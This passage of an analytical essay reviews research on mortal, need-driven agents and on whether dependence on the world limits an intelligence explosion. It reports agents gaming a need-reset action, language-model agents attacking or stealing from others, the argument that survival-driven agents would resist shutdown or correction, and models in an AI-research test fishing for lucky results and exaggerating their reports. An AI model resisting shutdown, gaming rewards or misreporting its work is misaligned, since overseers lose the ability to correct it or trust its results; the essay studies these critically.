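2. Maintaining itself for a long time requires empowerment. This step is argued. Jorge Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues (2024) built agents that seek a wide variety of future actions and states, and these agents avoided death and went straight to food when their energy was low. But that shows that seeking options can lead to survival, which is the reverse of this step.
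3. Keeping options open in a changing world requires a model of causes that also works in unfamiliar situations. This is argued too. In earlier work that Christov-Moore and colleagues cite, agents that used their internal state to select behavior outperformed others, but nobody compared mortal agents with agents that reset.
4. Other agents can widen or narrow an agent's options, so it pays to keep them in good condition. This is argued, and the main experiment that bears on it had a mixed result.
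5. An agent that is part of its world has no fixed border, so a partner it can rely on may become part of what it treats as itself. This is argued, and no experiment has shown an agent making this change on its own.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also built an agent that gave up some of its own freedom so that a simulated pet could move around more, but the pet's states were already among those the agent was trying to vary.

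### Agents with needs

Researchers have built many simpler agents with needs, though most are not mortal in the strict sense. Homeostasis keeps an animal's temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within narrow limits. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how to turn it into a reward. An agent's *drive* measures how far its internal state is from the ideal, and anything that reduces the drive is rewarding, so food rewards an agent only when it is hungry.

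Needs can also conflict. In *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation* (2026), a simulated forager on a 6-by-6 grid dies if it runs too low on food, water or oxygen. Drinking puts it underwater, where its oxygen falls by two levels per step. Oxygen recovers by one level per step on land, so the forager needs two steps there to recover the oxygen it loses in each step of drinking.

Rewards for reducing a drive have a ceiling. If *D*₀ is the drive at the start and *D*_T the drive at the end, everything in between cancels out:

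(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … + (*D*_T₋₁ − *D*_T) = *D*₀ − *D*_T

An agent can't collect more relief than the drive it started with, which might limit what it can gain by cheating. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with agents that had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The agents had three artificial needs, which they relieved by seeing something new, picking something up or opening a door. Metoyer then gave them an extra action that reset all three needs to zero.

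Agents learned the task in 71 of 80 training runs without the reset action, but in only 2 of 80 with it. Yet ignoring the task could earn them a reward of at most 0.75, whereas resetting their needs once or twice and then reaching the goal would have earned at least 1.46 on every layout that Metoyer checked. The learning method never found this better strategy. The agents' needs stayed low, and their choice of actions stayed close to random.

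In one setting, agents without needs learned the task in 11 of 20 runs. Agents with needs but no reset action learned it in all 20, while agents with needs and a reset action learned it in only 1. A penalty of 0.1 per reset raised that last figure to 20.

A supporter of mortal agents could reply that these agents cheated because cheating did them no harm, whereas an animal that silences its hunger without eating will starve. But an agent that has to starve to learn this will be dead before it can change its behavior.

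### Feeding a partner

In *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, Yoshida and Man (2025) tested whether agents with needs would help each other. They based their simulation on an experiment in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. At each step one agent, the possessor, either eats or passes food to a partner that can't reach any. Each agent's energy is either high or low, and high energy has a 10% chance of dropping to low at each step. The possessor's drive is 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when it is low, so a meal is worth about 2.94 to a hungry possessor.

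Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the possessor, with 20 runs each. The first had only its own drive. The second could also see the partner's energy. For the third, they instead added half of the partner's drive to the possessor's, which made feeding a hungry partner worth about 1.47. The fourth combined both changes.

Only the two versions with the added drive learned to share. Seeing that the partner was hungry made little difference by itself, though it helped the fourth version pass food when the partner needed it most. In a later test, the possessor had to infer the partner's energy from an outward "expression." Pairs lasted about 350 steps when the possessor only knew about the need, about 2,100 when it shared the need, and 2,600 to 2,800 when it did both. The possessor learned to read these expressions by studying its own, which worked because both agents, unlike a robot and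 a person, expressed their states the same way.

Christov-Moore and colleagues consider Yoshida and Man's work the most direct support for their own account of care. It does show that an agent will help another if the other's need counts as its own. But Yoshida and Man wrote the partner's need into the agent's drive, so the agent did not learn from experience to treat that need as its own.

A run ended for both agents if either one stayed low for ten steps in a row, so the possessor's own survival depended on its partner. Without the added drive, it still didn't share. This result doesn't refute the idea that self-interest leads to helping, because living longer didn't in itself increase the possessor's reward. Apart from a small effect of discounting later rewards, its total reward depended only on its drive at the start and end of the run, after which the simulation began again. A better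 test would use agents that lose something when a partner dies, without adding the partner's need to their drive.

### Language models with something to lose

*Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) argues that most AI systems lack "internal embodiment," a lasting model of their own internal state. Researchers can describe such a state to a language model. In *Survival at Any Cost?* (2025), for example, when a simulated stress hormone passes a threshold, the model reads that it feels a strong sense of guilt.

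*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, could keep a number close to a target for 100 steps while random events pushed it up and down. Both models mostly succeeded. With two independent numbers to control, they often did well at first but then let one grow far beyond its target. In one of its ten runs, GPT-4o mini kept increasing the amount it added, until it was adding 325 in a single step and the number was almost 11,000 above its target of 100. Under the scoring rules, that step earned 325 points and lost more than 100,000.

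One possible explanation is that the models were continuing the pattern of their own earlier answers. Pihlakas and Kuriakose present selected examples instead of failure rates, and newer models may do better. The models had no needs of their own, because nothing happened to them when a number left its range. The experiment tested only whether they could follow instructions about needs.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) had eight models control agents on a grid. The agents used up energy and died when it ran out. The researchers told the models that they could die but never instructed them to survive. In one test, two agents stood side by side with little energy and no food. GPT-4o attacked the other agent in 83% of trials and two Gemini models did so in 50%, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its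 energy in 83% of trials. Telling GPT-4o that it was a player in a simulation game reduced its attacks to 17%. The percentages are consistent with only six trials per model, in which case 83% would be five out of six.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure. Seven of the eight models always complied when the path was safe. When it led through poison that the instructions described as deadly, four models complied only a third of the time and three still always complied. Masumori and Ikegami attribute the refusals to a survival instinct that the models absorbed from human writing. A simpler explanation is that a dead agent can't bring back treasure. The models that went ahead got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, presumably because the poison killed them.

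On either explanation, the models showed both self-protection and generosity without ever having been at risk. That weakens the case that an agent must be mortal to behave in these ways.

Depending on a shared resource didn't reliably make language models cooperate. In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems* (2025), groups of models harvested apples that grew back more slowly as fewer remained. The models exhausted the supply within 250 steps, while groups of people kept theirs going for 1,000 steps, even with slower regrowth. The people weren't in danger of starving, though they may have brought habits from lives in which food matters. In *TerraLingua* (2026), where agents can observe their remaining energy and time, two agents got into a cycle of stealing each other's energy, and one described its theft as self-defense.

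### Would embodied machines share human values?

Cruz (2019), in *Shared Moral Foundations of Embodied Artificial Intelligence*, made an earlier case for optimism in response to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal. Cruz accepts this in principle, but he thinks a truly intelligent machine would need a body, or at least need to perceive and think as if it had one. It would then face the conditions that gave rise to human morality: resources are limited, individuals need one another to flourish, and everyone relies on shared tools, knowledge and culture.

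Cruz doesn't expect such machines to behave better than people. Scarcity forces agents to deal with one another, but he lists conflict and deception among the ways they might do it. Embodied machines could therefore face the same moral questions as people and answer them badly. He also argues that a machine with goals too different from ours wouldn't seem intelligent to us. That makes his conclusion partly a matter of definition, and a machine can do harm whether or not anyone considers it intelligent.

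A related argument is that the body regulates its temperature, blood sugar and much else without the person's knowledge, so an AI system that learns what people value only from what they say and choose will miss some of what they need. For example, a teenager with anorexia may insist that she shouldn't eat when her heart is close to failing. But the body's needs shouldn't always take priority. A dying patient may refuse treatment while their body is still working to survive, and physiology can't settle whether a machine should follow the patient's wishes or the body's needs. A machine could also learn about blood sugar from sensors and textbooks without having a body of its own.

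Many embodied, mortal creatures don't care about each other. Wolves and deer are both vulnerable, but wolves still hunt deer. The larvae of some parasitic wasps feed on a living caterpillar and depend on its survival only for a while. They eat its vital organs last, which keeps their food fresh.

A purely self-interested agent will help another only if

*p* × *v* > *c*

where *c* is the cost of helping, *p* is how much the help raises the other's chance of survival, and *v* is what the other's survival is worth to the helper. Suppose a meal costs 1 unit and raises a partner's chance by 30 percentage points. If the partner is worth 5 units, helping gains 1.5 and is worthwhile. If a replacement is easy to find and the partner is worth only 2, helping gains 0.6 and isn't.

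Christov-Moore and colleagues answer that exploiting others often backfires over time because it reduces everyone's options, and that going it alone may look best only until an agent tries cooperating. But they limit the claim to "sufficiently interdependent" settings and leave competition between such agents to future work. An AI system that could run its own power plants and make its own chips would need people much less. Its care for people would then have to rest on the fifth step, in which it comes to treat them as part of itself.

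### Switching off an agent built to survive

Switching an agent off permanently reduces its empowerment to zero, so an agent that acts to preserve its empowerment has a reason to prevent this. Almost any goal gives an agent some reason to avoid being switched off before achieving it. An agent built to survive always has this reason, whereas one built only to deliver a parcel loses it once the parcel arrives.

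Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that agents that must maintain themselves might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that powerful agents with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share people's priorities. They also expect an agent that understands irreversible harm to be wary of drastic actions. They cite no experiments in which mortal agents face shutdown or correction. Wariness of irreversible harm could also make an agent more likely to resist permanent shutdown, since that would be an irreversible harm to the agent itself.

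Designers could make a temporary shutdown harmless to the agent. The agent might then accept pauses, but it would still have a reason to resist permanent retirement. Designers could also give the agent's own needs less weight than its task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a setting that controls this balance, though the setting has nearly the opposite purpose, which is to keep success at a task from offsetting serious internal damage. For many jobs, a general drive to survive seems unnecessary. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger because it is programmed to, and its owner can still switch it off.

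In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that no design can remove the conflict, because any generally intelligent agent needs a drive for self-preservation to succeed in a complex and dangerous world, and the independence that makes it useful also makes complete human control impossible. He bases this on animals, which have to look after themselves, whereas an AI system can leave much of its upkeep to its operators. Minai would settle for behavior that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, the standard we apply to well-behaved people and trained animals. That may be enough for one robot in a nursing home, but if a system makes a billion decisions a day and one in a million is unacceptable, it will make a thousand unacceptable decisions a day.

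## Whether dependence on the world limits machine intelligence

People do nearly all the upkeep of today's AI systems. These systems need electricity, chips, money, text and human labor, and a shortage of any of these could slow their progress. Some critics conclude that no AI could improve itself very quickly, because something outside it would always hold it up. Whether they are right depends on which inputs are scarce and how easily something else can replace them.

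### What a leading AI system draws on

The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centers worldwide used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world total, and would use more than twice as much by 2030. AI accounts for only part of this.

The chips depend on a few companies that are hard to replace. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest patterns on chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI processors. A government can use bottlenecks like these to slow a rival, as the United States has tried to do by restricting chip exports to China. Some chips still get through, however. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia.

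All this is expensive. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle have committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*. About $1.3 trillion of this is for leases that have not started yet, some lasting 30 years, and not all of the rest is for data centers. Alphabet's commitments are nearly eight times what they were a year ago. Alphabet and Meta, two of the most profitable companies in history, are now spending more cash than they bring in, so the expansion depends partly on investors' willingness to wait for returns.

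Machine intelligence also depends on whether communities accept data centers. In November 2026, people in ten US states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data center construction (Political Wire, *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*, 2026). The data centers lost 40 of the 41 votes (Stanciuc, *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, 2026). *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) attributes the results to anger about utility costs and pollution. A company that loses a local vote can build somewhere else, so these votes probably delay the expansion of data centers and make it more expensive. Similar restrictions across whole states would have a much larger effect.

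Researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that people had written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, and that AI developers would use all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. Meta trained Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens.

Human labor is needed throughout, though sometimes in surprisingly small amounts. In 2022 OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers for its models to learn from. People preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Machines already do some of the repair work. Llama 3's training was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by faulty hardware. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and only three required much manual work.

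These inputs limit progress in different ways. A developer can copy existing text for almost nothing and use it for every new model. But electricity can be used only once, and a chip running one experiment can't run another at the same time. Developers could therefore build an AI system whose knowledge comes almost entirely from human writing without waiting for people to write more.

### Chollet's argument against an intelligence explosion

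An "intelligence explosion" would begin with an AI slightly better than people at designing AI. It would design a better AI, which would design a better one still, and machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In 2017 François Chollet, who created the neural network library Keras, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion." His argument runs roughly as follows:

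1. Intelligence is fitted to particular situations. No method of solving problems beats chance on average across all possible problems, and a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for more than a few days.
2. People's surroundings limit them more than their brains do. People with extremely high IQs don't have proportionally extreme power over the world, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would have had little to learn from.
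3. Most human ability is stored in civilization, in the form of books, tools and institutions. It has taken billions of brains to get close to building a superhuman AI, so no single mind, human or artificial, could build a better one alone.
4. When one part of a system improves, other parts hold it back. Scientific discoveries make further discoveries easier, yet science has advanced at a roughly steady pace.

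Chollet uses the ecological view to predict that AI would help civilization keep improving at about the rate it always has. He concludes that giving an AI a better "brain" would not set off an intelligence explosion.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered Chollet passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Yudkowsky doesn't deny that intelligence depends on its environment, and says he knows of no major technical writer who does, but he denies that this dependence means machine intelligence must improve slowly.

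The no-free-lunch theorem covers all possible problems, including those with no pattern. If every sequence of coin tosses were equally likely, a thousand heads in a row would be no guide to the next toss. The real world has patterns, and some methods can exploit many more of them than others. Suppose one method always gives a coin a 73% chance of landing heads. Another, Laplace's rule, estimates the chance as (*M* + 1)/(*M* + *N* + 2) after *M* heads and *N* tails. After 73 heads and 27 tails, Laplace's rule gives 72.5%. After 7 heads and 93 tails, it gives 7.8%, while the first method still gives 73%. Laplace's rule needs some data on each coin, but not much. Yudkowsky says that an AI might similarly need three days to learn to control an octopus's body, and that this delay would hardly matter.

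This reply is a convincing argument against using the theorem. How much experience an AI needs is an empirical question, and the answer varies greatly between tasks. The controller trained on many simulated humanoids needed no retraining for new bodies, but a researcher who wants to know whether a drug prevents dementia may have to wait years.

Yudkowsky points out that all human brains are very similar. Einstein's was not 100 times larger than other people's or 10,000 times faster, so we can learn little from the achievements of brilliant people about what a very different mind could do. He also asks why Chollet's argument wouldn't also imply that humans can't do much better than chimpanzees. The comparison partly supports Chollet, because people with brains much like ours lived for hundreds of thousands of years before anyone farmed, so their brains alone were not enough. But chimpanzees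 have never built a civilization, so the brain mattered as well as the surroundings. The history of our species therefore can't show that improving only one of them would have little effect.

A large group doesn't always outperform a single mind. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands of players who coordinated their moves online. The best Go players have centuries of recorded games to learn from, and no human could work out the game's strategy alone and then beat them. AlphaGo Zero did this in three days.

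But Go is an unusually favorable case. AlphaGo Zero was able to play almost five million games against itself in those three days because a game of Go requires only computation. An AI that designed new batteries would have to wait for someone to build and test them, unless its simulations were good enough to replace most of the tests.

**Held back by other parts.** Yudkowsky replies that the world economy also depends on many inputs, yet it has grown exponentially because people find ways around shortages. He broadly accepts that science has advanced only steadily in recent decades, but he blames badly run human institutions for that. Economists have found some support for both sides. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020) calculated that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Yet the doublings continued at a fairly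 regular pace, so chips still improved exponentially.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak takes a position between the two. He agrees with Chollet that intelligence alone rarely explains why some individuals had so much influence, but he thinks a simulated population of even average people would speed up science if it were large and fast enough. He also disputes that science advances at a steady pace, because science keeps producing tools for more science. For example, quantum physics helped people build computers, which now run simulations for physicists. Barak expects this kind of toolmaking, rather than a population of artificial geniuses, to drive further acceleration.

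### How much a bottleneck slows things down

Chollet says that bottlenecks will appear, while Yudkowsky says they may not matter much. A simple calculation makes this disagreement more precise. Suppose researchers spend 20 days of a 100-day project waiting for experiments and the other 80 thinking and writing code. If AI makes the thinking and coding 100 times faster, those 80 days shrink to 0.8, and the project takes 20.8 days, about 4.8 times as fast as before.

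In general, if a fraction *f* of the work can't be sped up and the rest becomes *s* times faster, the total gain is

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same argument in 1967 about computers with many processors. With *f* = 0.2, the gain can never exceed 1/0.2, or 5, because even infinitely fast thinking would leave 20 days of waiting. More computing power would raise this limit by speeding up the experiments, which is one reason to spend trillions of dollars on data centers. If the experiments also took half as long, the gain would be 1/(0.1 + 0.008), or 9.3.

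The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same work in the same proportions. Yudkowsky guessed that making computers 1,000 times faster would speed up AI research by at most a factor of 5, whereas making the researchers' brains 1,000 times faster might speed it up by a factor of 50. If faster computers gave anything like the full factor of 5, the formula would imply that computers took up about 80% of the time. A factor of 50 from faster brains would imply that people took up about 98% of it, and the two shares add up to more than 100%. Both guesses could then be right only if the researchers changed how they worked, and Yudkowsky expected that very fast thinkers would run smaller experiments that finished sooner.

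Economists measure this flexibility by the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which describes how easily one input can take the place of another. If researchers have a fixed amount of computing power and *s* times as much labor, a standard model gives a gain of

[*f* + (1 − *f*)*s*^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 0.5 this is the earlier formula, and at σ = 1 it becomes *s*^(1 − *f*). The table shows the results for *f* = 0.2 as labor becomes a better substitute for computing power.

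| Elasticity, σ | Gain from 100 times as much labor | Highest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 24 | 625 |
| 1 | 40 | No limit |
| 2.6 | 71 | No limit |

If σ is zero, extra labor is useless without extra computing power, and Chollet is right about this bottleneck. If σ is 0.8, there is still a limit, but it is so high that something else would probably stop progress first.

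In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. One version of their model gave about 2.6, which would mean that labor replaces computing power easily. The other version measured computing power by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of the leading models, which had grown much larger over the decade, and gave a value close to zero. Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are a good guide to what will work in a large model. If they are, clever researchers can get by with little computing power; otherwise they have to wait for the large runs. Data from four companies can't settle this, so the estimates are compatible with almost every row of the table.

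### Is AI speeding up AI research?

Evidence from inside AI companies is more direct. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If that 26% had taken no time and the rest had continued at its old pace, research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, if the work Claude led had not been holding up progress.

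The amount of code has grown much faster. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026) calculates from this that researchers more than doubled their output, assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small METR team spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.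 Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against the strongest version of Chollet's argument, in which other parts of the system quickly cancel out any gain. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, where an AI can easily find out whether it has succeeded.

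Research involves finding an idea worth coding as well as writing the code. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could do the whole job. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their results with a method that people had recently published and neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

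On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's method gave 35% of the improvement that the human method did. The method also slowed training, and Owen and Bye put the figure at 15% after accounting for this. Fable 5's method gave no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and both wrote reports that made their methods sound more original and effective than they were. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints."

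Because of these reports, people had to check every result. Checking is slow and hard to delegate to a model that may also exaggerate, so unreliable AI researchers increase *f*, however fast they work. Newer models that had probably read about the human method during training still failed to match it, which suggests carrying out ideas is also a bottleneck.

The test used a single method as its standard. Models are also improving quickly. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which AI systems had to reproduce published results. The systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark 15 months later. AI may therefore be able to speed up work next year that it can't speed up this year, which would lower *f*.

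### How high are the limits?

People who closely study AI companies disagree about how much of the work is a bottleneck. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require making its researchers roughly 40 times as fast, about ten times the speedup it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that about five times as fast would be enough.

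In the bottleneck formula, this seemingly enormous disagreement corresponds to a modest difference in *f*, which would be about 0.49 for Anthropic and 0.38 for Redwood Research. The highest possible gains would be 2.05 and 2.67, respectively. Near the limit, a small error in *f* makes a huge difference to how much faster the researchers would need to be. Nobody has measured *f* accurately enough to choose between these figures, and both assume that researchers can't find a way around the bottleneck.

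Dependence on the world therefore shows where limits could arise, but not how high they are. An AI company that runs short of chips, electricity or people to check its results will slow down. To predict by how much, we would have to know what share of the work needs the scarce input, how easily something else can replace it and how quickly its supply can grow. Neither Chollet's premises nor Yudkowsky's examples, which come mostly from board games, provide these numbers. Even a low limit could allow very fast change, since a fivefold speedup would fit ten years of research into two.
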